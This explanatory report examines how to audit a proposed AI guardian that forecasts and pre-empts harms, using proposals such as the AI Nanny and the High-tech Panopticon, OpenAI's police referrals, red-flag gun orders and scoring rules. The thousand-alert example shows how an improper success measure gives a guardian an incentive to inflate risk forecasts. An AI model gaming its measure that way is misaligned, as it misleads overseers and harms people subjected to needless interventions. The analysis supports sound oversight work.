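# Auditing an AI guardian's preventive interventions when the prevented harm cannot be observed

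## Why does an AI guardian's record not show whether its interventions were needed?

An AI guardian is a proposed AI system with limited authority to prevent serious harms it forecasts. For example, it would watch for signs of a planned attack or an engineered epidemic, estimate how likely the harm is, and step in beforehand by warning someone, blocking a purchase or sending the police. Nobody has built one on the scale its proposers imagine. Writers on the future of technology have discussed versions of the idea since about 2001, mostly because they expect that small groups will one day be able to do enormous damage and ordinary policing will reach them too late.

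An institution with such powers ought to account for how it uses them, but a guardian that stops an attack before it begins has difficulty showing that the intervention was needed. The only visible result is that the person did not attack, which would look the same if they had never meant to. A fire brigade doesn't have this problem, because the neighbours can see the fire it puts out.

### The proposals

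The "AI Nanny" is the version of an AI guardian whose role is described in the most detail. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep the planet under control while humanity worked out what to do next. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the nanny's task is to delay or permanently prevent the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines far beyond human intelligence start to drive events.

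Goertzel gives the nanny access to worldwide surveillance, online and physical, and control of a large force of robots. It is also connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. One of its built-in goals is to stop anyone from developing technology that would interfere with its other goals.

Goertzel also requires the nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is arbitrary. It must have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand, and it must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals. These limits constrain the nanny's aims but don't check its forecasts. The nanny itself has to predict what the majority would oppose, and people's opinion of a raid on a laboratory would depend mostly on whether the laboratory was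 about to release something dangerous. A nanny that overrates the danger will therefore also overrate the public's approval. None of the limits requires it to show afterwards that a given intervention prevented anything. Goertzel also openly accepts that there may be no way back. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw soon after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

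Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, which LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises: programming a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of programming a fully "friendly" superintelligence. Their objection concerns whether the nanny would have the right goals, but the audit problem remains even if it does. A guardian that had the right goals but estimated probabilities badly could act against thousands of people who posed no threat, and its record might still look excellent.

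In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If such a technology is cheap and easy to use, even a very small number of people who want to use it are too many, and deterrence will not stop all of them. He argues that "preventive policing" could stop them if it were good enough to intercept anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction.

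Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately sinister vignette, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and relays anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In a small fraction of cases, this ends in an arrest. Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason to favour such capacities, which has to be weighed against reasons he leaves aside.

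He specifies more oversight than Goertzel does. Automated systems and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised feed, which goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it should. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information she needs. These are sensible protections against a corrupt officer or a government that turns the cameras on its opponents, but they do much less to protect against an honest officer's mistakes. The hundred citizens can judge whether a man's behaviour looks alarming, but nobody learns whether he would have caused harm if he had not been stopped.

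Bostrom imagines frightened states locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might well support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose a state did this and no further city fell. Its record would show the same full prisons and intact cities whether the policy had caught every plotter or the indicators were worthless and there were no plotters left to catch.

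The oldest of the proposals is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "sysop" (short for system operator), which has its own section in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a critic's recollection of a talk from around 2001, describes the sysop as a superintelligence with absolute control that enforces safety and prevents rogue AIs. If its control were literally absolute, no outside body could make it open its files, so any accountability would have to come from its designers.

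### One case, two outcomes

An alert is a case in which the guardian forecasts a serious harm and considers acting. Every alert has what statisticians call two potential outcomes: what happens if the guardian acts, and what happens if no one does. A guardian that thinks clearly about an alert will have a probability of harm for each. The no-action forecast is its stated probability that the harm will occur if no one intervenes, and the action forecast is its stated probability that the harm will occur even if it intervenes. The case for acting depends on how much lower the action forecast is than the no-action forecast.

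An AI guardian either intervenes or doesn't, so only one of the two possible outcomes ever happens. If it sends the police to a man's door, no one can observe what would have happened had they stayed away, which is called the counterfactual outcome. Better cameras would not help, because that outcome never took place.

With both outcomes in view, alerts fall into four groups:

| | Harm if the guardian acts | No harm if the guardian acts |
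|---|---|---|
| **Harm if no one acts** | the intervention fails | the intervention is needed |
| **No harm if no one acts** | the intervention causes the harm | the intervention is superfluous |

An intervention was needed if the harm would have occurred without it and did not occur with it. Whether it was justified, meaning reasonable on the evidence at the time, is a separate question. Once the guardian has acted, its record shows only whether harm followed, not whether harm would have occurred if it had not acted. If no harm followed, the intervention may have been needed or superfluous. If harm followed, the guardian may have failed to stop an attack that was coming anyway, or it may have provoked one, as when a police visit drives an unstable person to violence.

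### A thousand alerts

The ambiguity of single cases remains even when many cases are considered together. An invented example with round numbers shows why.

A guardian raises 1,000 alerts in one year. For each alert, it forecasts a 10% chance of harm if it does not act, and it acts on all of them. Twenty of the harms occur anyway. Its operator publishes a summary claiming that the guardian prevented 80 harms, because the forecasts implied 100 and only 20 happened.

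The 20 in that sum is a count. The 100 is the guardian's own opinion, multiplied by a thousand. Nobody observed what happens to these alerts when no one acts, since the guardian acted every time, and so the true no-action rate could be 10% or something quite different. Here are three possibilities, setting chance variation aside:

| True no-action rate | Harms if no one had acted | Harms on record | Effect of the guardian, on balance |
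|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 80 averted |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | none averted |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 10 added |

In the first row, the guardian works very well. In the second, it has overstated the danger fivefold and intruded on a thousand people over a year for no net benefit. In the third, the public would have been safer without it. The third column is the same in every row, so an auditor cannot tell from the complete record of alerts, forecasts, interventions and outcomes which row is true.

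The totals show only the net effect of the interventions, which may have caused some harms while preventing others. In the 2% row, 20 harms occur with the guardian and 20 would have occurred without it. The interventions may have changed nothing, or they may have prevented 20 harms and caused 20 to other people. In the 10% row, the number of needed interventions could be anywhere from 80 (if the guardian caused none of the 20 recorded harms) to 100 (if it caused all of them). So even an auditor who learned the true no-action rate would know the net effect but not which interventions were needed.

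Waiting for more data does not help either. After ten such years, the record holds 10,000 alerts and 200 harms, enough to estimate that harm follows about 2% of the time when the guardian acts. If the guardian had also stated an action forecast of 2% for each alert, the auditors could confirm that it was right on average. This would not be evidence about the no-action forecast, because the record would still contain no alert on which anyone had seen the outcome without action.

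The operator's summary measures success as forecast harms minus actual harms, so the guardian gets more credit the more it exaggerates the risk. If it had stated a 30% chance of harm for every alert and done everything else the same, the summary would have credited it with preventing 280 harms. A guardian trained or funded on this measure would have an incentive to forecast higher risks.

Failures to intervene are much easier to see than unneeded interventions. A threat that no one acts on can end in a disaster with victims, journalists and lawyers, while an unneeded intervention usually leaves one aggrieved person who cannot prove that he was harmless. Whoever runs a guardian is therefore under more pressure to intervene than to hold back.

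### A small counterpart: OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI already runs a system that resembles a small-scale guardian. It scans conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, for signs of planned violence and reports some users to the police. The software has far less authority than Goertzel's nanny, since people at OpenAI decide whether to refer a user and the police then decide what to do. But in both cases, a forecast of harm leads to an intervention, and usually nothing more is heard afterwards.

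OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company comes to refer a user to law enforcement. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then read it alongside surrounding conversations and the user's behaviour over time, because the software can detect worrying signals without identifying intent. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that assesses risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

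The referral criteria are deliberately flexible. A user can meet them without naming a target, a means and a time, since people who plan violence may not tell a chatbot all of that. This is reasonable, but it also makes a referral harder to prove wrong later. The policy does not attach a probability to "imminent and credible", whereas the guardian in the example gave an estimate of 10%, which an auditor might, with luck, eventually compare with other evidence. The policy does provide for appeals, but these concern enforcement decisions such as bans, where the question is whether the user broke the rules. A user can break OpenAI's rules about violent content even if they were never going to hurt anyone.

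Six months later, in a post of October 30, 2026 titled "Community safety report and new protections for teens", OpenAI reported making over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI added in the post that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

That is a claim about counterfactual outcomes, because saying that OpenAI disrupted a plot implies that the plot would otherwise have gone further. Rijo reports that the post links to two news stories in support.

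A Kyrgyz news site, citing the BBC, reports the case of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The accusation is that he spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his son, who is eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

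The intervention may well have saved a child's life. The man's two months of ugly talk may also never have led to anything more, and the boy would be unharmed in either case. The lawyer's complaint matters because judging what the man would have done requires both halves of the conversation. The chatbot's replies would show whether he was steadily planning or the chatbot was drawing him out. If the reported dates are right, this best-documented example of a disrupted plot is also not one of the 200 referrals it is supposed to illustrate. Counting back 54 days from August 13 puts the start of his detention around June 20, before the third quarter began.

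The other story, from the Florida television station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Because cyberstalking is an act someone has already committed, a referral that exposes it can be proper and still be weak evidence that a violent plot was under way.

Two cases out of more than 200 would not settle much even if both were clear, since OpenAI chose them. Rijo lists what the post leaves out: which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from. Denominators would be useful because making 200 referrals from 250 investigations is a very different practice from making 200 from 20,000.

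They would not show whether the referrals were needed, though. If OpenAI revealed that half of the referrals had led to arrests, we would learn that the police also took those threats seriously, often because of the same messages. But an arrest ends any chance of seeing what the person would have done. It would be more useful to know how many people OpenAI's investigators looked at closely and decided not to report, and what those people went on to do, which Rijo does not list.

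OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with a new edition every six months. It is meant to cover violence prevention and how well the company's safeguards work, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The post does not name the metrics, and Rijo points out that this leaves OpenAI to decide which findings are meaningful. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this keeps happening. These interventions will increase the number of unseen outcomes. Some of those users will calm down, but, as in the thousand-alert problem, the record will not show whether they would have done so anyway.

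### Ways to audit a guardian

The guardian's ordinary record does not contain the information needed to choose between the rows of the table. There are six main proposals for getting that information or managing without it. The guardian could register its forecasts before acting, so that outsiders can score them by a fixed rule once the outcomes are known. Auditors could follow up untreated cases, the alerts and near-alerts on which no one acted, because these show what happens without intervention. Under deliberate withholding, the guardian would not act on some alerts, chosen at random with a known probability, which creates untreated cases but accepts the risk of harm in them. A sealed prediction is a forecast that the guardian fixes and dates in advance but keeps secret until a set time or event, so that no one can react to it or quietly revise it. Analysts could try to estimate the outcome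 that did not occur from comparable cases and from what they know about how such harms arise. An independent inquiry board with access to records and witnesses could review past decisions and ask what the guardian knew, what it did and what else was likely to have happened.

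## What can it mean to show that an intervention was needed?

An operator who claims that a guardian works could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The no-action forecasts were calibrated | Of the alerts with a 10% forecast, about one in ten would end in harm if no one acted |
| The interventions reduced harm on average | Harm follows less often than it would have in the same cases without action |
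| A particular intervention was needed | In that case, harm would have occurred without the intervention and did not occur with it |
| A particular intervention was justified | Acting was reasonable on the evidence available at the time |

A guardian's forecasts can be calibrated even when its interventions are useless. It might be right that one alert in ten would end in harm, but respond with warning letters that nobody reads, so that one in ten still does. Another guardian might greatly overestimate the risk, forecasting 10% when the true figure is 4%, and still halve the harm by bringing the rate down to 2%.

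Whether an intervention was needed is also a separate question from whether it was justified. If the police raid the wrong flat because of a typing error and happen to find a bomb set for that evening, the raid was needed, although nothing they knew justified it. The opposite case, a justified intervention that was not needed, is far more common, and it is the normal case when the harm is rare.

### When is an intervention justified?

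The standard rule in decision theory compares expected losses. Let p0 be the no-action forecast and p1 the action forecast. If no one acts, the expected loss is p0 times the loss that the harm would cause. If the guardian acts, the expected loss is p1 times that loss, plus the cost of the intervention itself, which includes what it does to a person who may be harmless. Acting is therefore better when

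(p0 − p1) × loss > cost of acting

With forecasts of 10% and 2%, the difference is 0.08, so the harm must be at least 12.5 times as bad as the intervention. A polite police visit passes easily if the harm is a murder. A year in detention is harder to defend, because the state would be locking up twelve or thirteen people for a year for each murder it averted. A high p0 alone is not enough to pass. If a guardian is certain an attack is coming but cannot stop it, it gains nothing by harassing the suspect. An intervention can also pass this test and still be the wrong choice if a milder one would lower the risk almost as much.

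The rule is hardest to accept when the possible loss is enormous. A 1% chance of losing a city of a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which would outweigh the imprisonment of almost anyone. Bostrom's frightened states would therefore be following the rule correctly when they filled their prisons with people above the 1% line. Many legal systems limit what the state may do to one person for the sake of others. The rule doesn't include such limits, so an auditor who wants to respect them has to add them separately.

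The rule also takes the forecasts as given. A guardian that states 10% when its evidence supports only 2% will pass its own test. The auditor has to judge whether 10% was a reasonable reading of the evidence. A record of calibrated forecasts in similar cases would be good evidence that it was. This is difficult, but it doesn't require knowing what would have happened without the intervention.

### The probability of necessity

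To say that an intervention was needed is to make a claim about what would have happened in a single case without it. In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl made this kind of claim precise by defining the "probability of necessity", the probability that one event would not have happened without another, given that both happened. For example, a court may need to know how likely it is that a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without the drug. For a guardian, the two events are the intervention and the absence of harm, so the probability of necessity is the chance that harm would have occurred if the guardian had not acted, given that it acted and no harm occurred.

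Data on how often harm occurs generally cannot determine this number exactly, but *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2000, gives limits on it. Let r0 and r1 be the true rates of harm without and with action, as opposed to the forecasts p0 and p1. The limits follow from counting the four groups of alerts described earlier, in which the intervention is needed, fails, causes the harm or is superfluous.

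1. Without action, harm occurs in the "needed" and "fails" groups, so their shares add up to r0.
2. With action, harm occurs in the "fails" and "causes" groups, so their shares add up to r1.
3. By step 1, the needed share is r0 minus the failing share. By step 2, the failing share is at most r1. The needed share is therefore at least r0 − r1, and it can't be below zero.
4. The failing share can't be below zero either, so the needed share is at most r0. It also can't exceed 1 − r1, the share of all alerts that end without harm.
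5. The auditor wants the needed share among the cases that ended without harm, so both limits have to be divided by 1 − r1.

The result is that, among cases in which the guardian acted and no harm followed, the share that needed the action lies between

max(0, (r0 − r1) / (1 − r1)) and min(1, r0 / (1 − r1))

For the thousand alerts, with r0 at 10% and r1 at 2%, this gives 8.2% to 10.2%, which is the same 80 to 100 needed interventions divided by the 980 cases that ended quietly. About nine in ten of the interventions in those cases were therefore unnecessary in hindsight, although the programme averted 80 harms. The operator could accurately cite the harms averted, and its critics could accurately cite the share of unnecessary interventions.

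The probability of necessity is the share of the 980 quiet cases in which the intervention was needed. It is easily confused with the guardian's 80% reduction in the rate of harm, which is a share of the 100 harms that would have occurred without the guardian.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a product more than doubled the risk of injury. If the comparison is fair, more than doubling the risk makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused a given injury. The equivalent standard for a guardian would be very demanding. If r1 were 2%, r0 would have to exceed 51% before the formula guaranteed that a given quiet case had more likely than not needed its intervention. Insisting on this standard would forbid the guardian to act on a 10% threat, however terrible the harm.

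The range of 8.2% to 10.2% is narrow because r1 is small. Most of the uncertainty is in r0, which the guardian's ordinary record does not show. If r0 were 2%, the range would be 0% to 2%. r0 also has to be the rate for the cases on which the guardian acted. If the guardian acts only on the worst alerts, the rate of harm among the mild ones will underestimate r0.

### When does evidence about the case help?

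Tian and Pearl proved that no one can narrow their limits without more data or stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that the intervention never causes harm, but police visits sometimes provoke people. Under this assumption, the failing share is exactly r1 and the needed share equals the lower limit, 8.2%. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) derives single estimates instead of ranges, using either this kind of assumption or one about statistical independence, and notes that both may fail in practice.

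Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower limits by using measured characteristics of the cases. Suppose that 100 of the thousand people had already bought bomb-making materials, and that 82% of these would have gone ahead if left alone, compared with 2% of the other 900. Suppose also that when the guardian acts, harm follows 2% of the time in both groups. The totals are the same as before, 100 harms without action and 20 with it. But among the quiet cases, the intervention was needed for 82% to 84% of the buyers and for at most 2% of the rest. A guardian that forecast a 10% chance of harm without action for all thousand people would have been calibrated, but its forecast would have been far too low for the buyers and too high for everyone else.

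A characteristic helps in this way only if it separates people whose risks without intervention differ, and if someone has measured those risks. If a purchase looks sinister, that doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know how many such buyers go on to carry out the suspected harm.

Knowing how an intervention works can also tighten the limits, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to do this even when the causes are only partly known. For example, if an intervention could prevent a shooting only by seizing a weapon, it cannot have been needed where the police found no weapon and the person could not have got one.

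How people came to receive the treatment can also be informative. Tian and Pearl imagine a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, which suggests a 12.5% chance that the drug killed him. But among patients who decide for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Half of these patients are non-users, so deaths among non-users come to 14 in 1,000 of all patients, the same as the trial's death rate without the drug. This means that everyone who would have died without the drug chose not to take it. Mr. A did take it, so he would have lived without it, and the probability that the drug killed him rises from 12.5% to 100%.

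They chose the numbers to produce this result, but the example shows that an average from a good experiment can be far off for the kind of person who ends up being treated. An auditor who wanted to use the same method would need both an experiment and a record of what the guardian does when left to its own judgement.

### Cancer screening

Doctors who screen healthy people for cancer have a similar problem. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* (2015) explains that when every patient with a detected tumour gets treatment, nobody learns how those tumours would have developed untreated. Without screening, some of them would never have been noticed in the patient's lifetime, and detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis.

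Randomised trials can nevertheless estimate how common overdiagnosis is. Screening finds cancers early, so the screened group has many more diagnoses at first. The unscreened group then starts to catch up as its tumours cause symptoms. If it never catches up completely, the remaining gap is an estimate of overdiagnosis.

*Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to CAP, a British trial with more than 400,000 men. The trial randomly assigned general practices to invite men for a single blood test for prostate cancer or to carry on as usual. The screen found cancer in 1.19% of the invited men. After 15 years, an estimated 7.08% of the invited group and 6.94% of the other group had been diagnosed. Dividing the difference of 0.14 percentage points by 1.19% implies that 11.7% of the cancers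 found at the screen were excess (95% confidence interval 0% to 26.7%). That is about 260 of the 2,249 men whose cancer the screen detected, though no one can identify them individually.

The answer depended heavily on how long the researchers waited. The excess was about 80% of the screen-detected cancers after five years and about 40% after ten, so an auditor who stopped at five years would have judged most of the diagnoses unnecessary. A guardian's auditors would also have to choose how long to wait, since a man who has not attacked anyone within a year may still do so in the third year.

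Even with a trial of this size, experts' estimates differ by a factor of roughly two or more. Brentnall and colleagues, allowing for deaths from other causes, project overdiagnosis of 16% for men screened at 50 and 32% at 70. A model prepared for the UK's National Screening Committee gives 28% and 82% for the same ages, which Brentnall and colleagues consider far too high. For lung cancer, the review *Screening for lung cancer* (2025) found estimates ranging from −4% to 67%. The lowest must reflect chance or bias, because the number of overdiagnosed patients cannot be negative.

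Without randomisation, the estimates depend on statistical corrections. Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, followed 2.5 million women for up to 33 years, using the fact that England and Wales introduced screening area by area. They estimate that screening prevents one breast cancer death for every 118 to 136 women screened and increases diagnoses by only 2% to 4%. But in the raw data, screened women had 48% more diagnoses than women who had not been invited. Adjusting for age and calendar time changed this to 1% fewer, and correcting for the kind of women who accept invitations changed it to 2% to 4% more. Corrections this large very likely leave an error of a few percentage points.

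These percentages also have different denominators. The 11.7% for prostate cancer is a share of the cancers found at the screen, but the same excess is only about 2% of all prostate cancers diagnosed over the 15 years. An operator reporting on unnecessary interventions could choose the denominator that made its figure look better.

How much doctors can say about an individual patient depends on which characteristics predict overdiagnosis. Age matters a lot for prostate cancer. Brentnall and colleagues put overdiagnosis at 58% for a man screened at 80, mostly because he is likely to die of something else first. The appearance of the tumour may matter much less. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, a 2026 modelling study of a very early form of breast cancer, estimates overdiagnosis at 23.6% for the mildest grade and 17.5% for the most severe.

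### Court orders that remove guns

American courts make decisions that are closer to a guardian's. An extreme risk protection order, or "red flag" order, temporarily bars someone a judge considers dangerous from having or buying guns. According to *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders* (2026), these orders are available in 22 states, Washington D.C. and the U.S. Virgin Islands. At the hearing the state has to prove, typically by clear and convincing evidence, that the person poses a serious risk. It doesn't have to prove that the person would have shot anyone, so the court decides whether the order is justified, and no one decides whether it was needed.

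*Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute et al., 2019) describes 21 California cases in which the orders were meant to stop a mass shooting. The authorities recovered 52 firearms, and by August 2019 none of the threatened shootings had happened. The researchers checked this by searching the news for the subjects' names (Medical Xpress, *Case studies suggest that 'red flag' laws play a role*, 2019). They made no causal claim and wrote that it is "impossible to know" whether violence would have occurred otherwise. A press release on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, *Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws Work*, nevertheless says the study finds the orders "effective in preventing mass shootings".

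None of the 21 cases ended in a shooting, so the observed r1 is zero and both limits of the formula equal r0. The share of orders that were needed is therefore the share of threats that would have been carried out without an order, which we still don't know. The absence of shootings also isn't strong evidence that the orders worked. If one threat in twenty would have been carried out and the orders had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no shootings in 21 cases.

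Suicide is more common than mass shootings, so researchers have tried to estimate how many suicides the orders prevent. Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, found 45 suicides among 4,583 people subject to orders. They had no comparison group, so they used published fatality rates to estimate how many suicide attempts lay behind the 45 deaths. They then assumed that the same number of attempts would have taken place without the orders, but that 39% would have involved a gun, which makes an attempt far more likely to be fatal. This gave about 315 expected deaths, which works out to an estimated one suicide averted for every 17 orders. Where the petition had mentioned a risk of suicide, the estimate was one for every 13.

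The estimate depends largely on the assumed share of suicide attempts made with a gun. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, derived a share of 28% from the deaths of handgun owners in California, which makes the four-state estimate one suicide averted for every 23 orders. In an earlier study of 762 orders in Connecticut, Swanson's group had assumed 70% and estimated one suicide averted for every 10 orders. When Miller, Zhang and colleagues recalculated that estimate with 28%, the same 21 deaths implied one for every 22.

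The Connecticut calculation is even more fragile because it depends heavily on one of the 21 deaths. The method used was so rarely fatal that this death accounts for 77 of the 187 estimated attempts. If that person had survived, Miller and colleagues' approach would have given about one suicide averted for every 60 orders. Swanson and colleagues say they could not calculate confidence intervals for their estimate.

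If we accept the estimate of 315 expected deaths anyway, r0 is 6.9% and r1 is 1.0%. The formula then implies that, among the people who did not die by suicide, the order was needed to prevent suicide for about 6% to 7%. The others would not have died by suicide even without the order, and no one can identify which people needed it.

The same difficulty arises in newer studies of other outcomes. Pear, Schleimer and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order among respondents*, studied 679 people subject to these orders in California. Of the 683 cases, 97 involved threats of a mass shooting or an attack on several people. While the orders were in force, arrests for any offence were 55% lower than in the six months before, and arrests for gun violence were 80% lower. But arrests fell about as much where the court files documented no gun removal.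 The orders may have frightened people into behaving, or the files may be incomplete. People may also calm down after a crisis whatever the court does, and the researchers could not rule this out without a comparison group.

In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) compared counties in four states that had passed such laws with counties in eight that had not, and estimated that the laws prevented 675 firearm suicides. The estimate rests on a fall in the firearm suicide rate of 3.79 per 100,000 people in the first year after passage, the only year with a statistically significant effect. But the rate in the counties with the laws averaged only 2.1 per 100,000 over the whole period. For the estimate to be right, the rate would have had to climb to nearly three times that average without the laws, which is hard to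 believe.

The number of orders per suicide averted, 1 / (r0 − r1), restates the rule for justified action. An order is justified if the harm is more than that many times as bad as the intervention. At one suicide averted per 17 orders, an order is worth making if a life matters more than taking guns away from 17 people for up to about a year. Many people would accept that, and would still accept it at 60 orders per suicide averted. The policy can therefore be justified under a wide range of estimates, even though nobody can show that a particular order was needed. It would not be justified if the orders had no effect, and studies without a comparison group cannot rule that out.

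## What do pre-registered and scored forecasts show?

A forecast register is a list of predictions that the guardian has to enter before it acts and cannot change afterwards. It is the cheapest of the six designs, because it leaves the guardian's behaviour as it is, and most of the other designs need one anyway. Each alert would get an entry like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The man injures or kills someone with a gun or explosive |
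| Deadline | 90 days from entry |
| No-action forecast | 10%, if neither the guardian nor the police approach him |
| Action forecast | 2%, if the planned action goes ahead |
| Evidence relied on | Two purchases, eleven messages, a report from a former colleague |
| Planned action | One visit by two police officers within 24 hours |
| Time of entry | 3 March, 14:05, before the request reaches the police |

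The event must be something a stranger could look up and judge. "The man poses a serious threat" is too vague, because two honest auditors could disagree about it forever. Even careful wording sometimes fails. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents draft about 14,000 questions about public events and kept the best 1,499. They estimate that about 4% of these still had no usable answer, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. The agents that looked up the answers got about 5% wrong.

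Errors of that size matter little in their set, where 30% of the events happened, but a great deal when harms are rare. If 1,000 alerts lead to 10 real harms, and the judges wrongly record a harm in 1% of the other 990, the apparent rate of harm roughly doubles. A person should therefore check every recorded harm, which is practical because there are so few.

The no-action forecast needs the most careful definition. "If no one acts" could refer to the cases the guardian usually leaves alone, where harm is rare because the people involved already looked harmless. The register needs the probability of harm in this man's case if someone blocked the intervention. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same problem in political forecasting. The economy may tend to do badly after one party wins, but perhaps that party wins because the economy is already in trouble.

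If the police make their visit, auditors can check ninety days later whether the man has hurt anyone and score the action forecast of 2%, but they can never score the no-action forecast of 10%. If the guardian leaves him alone, they can score only the 10% forecast. If the police arrest him instead of talking to him, they can score neither, because nobody forecast what would happen after an arrest.

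Recording the 10% forecast is useful even though it is unscored. The record stops the operator from deciding later that the risk had been 30%, and it gives every other audit method a definite claim to test. The time of entry is only as trustworthy as whoever records it, but cryptographic sealing can solve this problem.

### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the usual way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower scores are better. A 10% forecast of harm scores 0.01 if no harm follows and 0.81 if harm follows.

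Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. If the true probability is p and the guardian states q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the true risk is 1%, a guardian that states 1% has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Stating 10% adds a penalty of 0.09² = 0.0081, which raises the expected score to 0.018, nearly twice as much.

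The operator's summary of the thousand alerts, forecast harms minus actual harms, was an improper scoring rule because a higher forecast always earned more credit. Replacing it with the Brier score would help only where someone observes what happens when the guardian does not act. A guardian that acts on every alert it rates at 10% will never incur the extra penalty of 0.0081, and it would not be penalized for stating 90% either. Scoring only the alerts it does not act on would create another distortion, because the guardian's forecast would then determine whether that forecast is scored.

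The Brier score also barely penalizes forecasters who ignore rare dangers. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true rate. If the true risk is 1%, a guardian that always states 0% has an expected score of 0.0100, almost the same as the 0.0099 for a perfect forecast. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A single harm after a forecast of 0% therefore brings an infinite penalty, which seems more appropriate when the harm is the loss of a city.

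Seismologists have shown how easy it is to choose a bad scoring rule. Some of their forecasting contests used a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats the models' forecasts as bets against each other. Serafini and colleagues proved that with three or more models, this score can favour a wrong forecast over the true probability. When they compared models one at a time against a reference model that estimated a 0.1% risk as 0.4%, a forecast of zero had the best expected score.

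Auditors would also want to check calibration, but a well-calibrated forecaster may not be very useful. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) tested four AI systems on the same questions and found that the best calibrated, Grok 4.20 Beta, was the least accurate overall. The paper compares Grok to a meteorologist who gives London's average chance of rain every day without looking at the radar. The guardian that gave the same 10% probability to the people buying bomb-making materials and to everyone else had this defect.

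### How many cases do rare harms require?

Suppose the guardian claims that a certain kind of alert ends in harm 1% of the time if no one acts. The auditors think this is an exaggeration. They find n alerts of this kind that everyone left alone, and none of them ended in harm. If the claim were right and the cases were independent, the probability of this would be 0.99ⁿ. By the usual convention, they can reject the claim once that probability falls to 5%:

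0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

They therefore need 299 untreated cases. The same calculation gives the numbers for other claims:

| Claimed rate of harm without action | Untreated cases needed, all without harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
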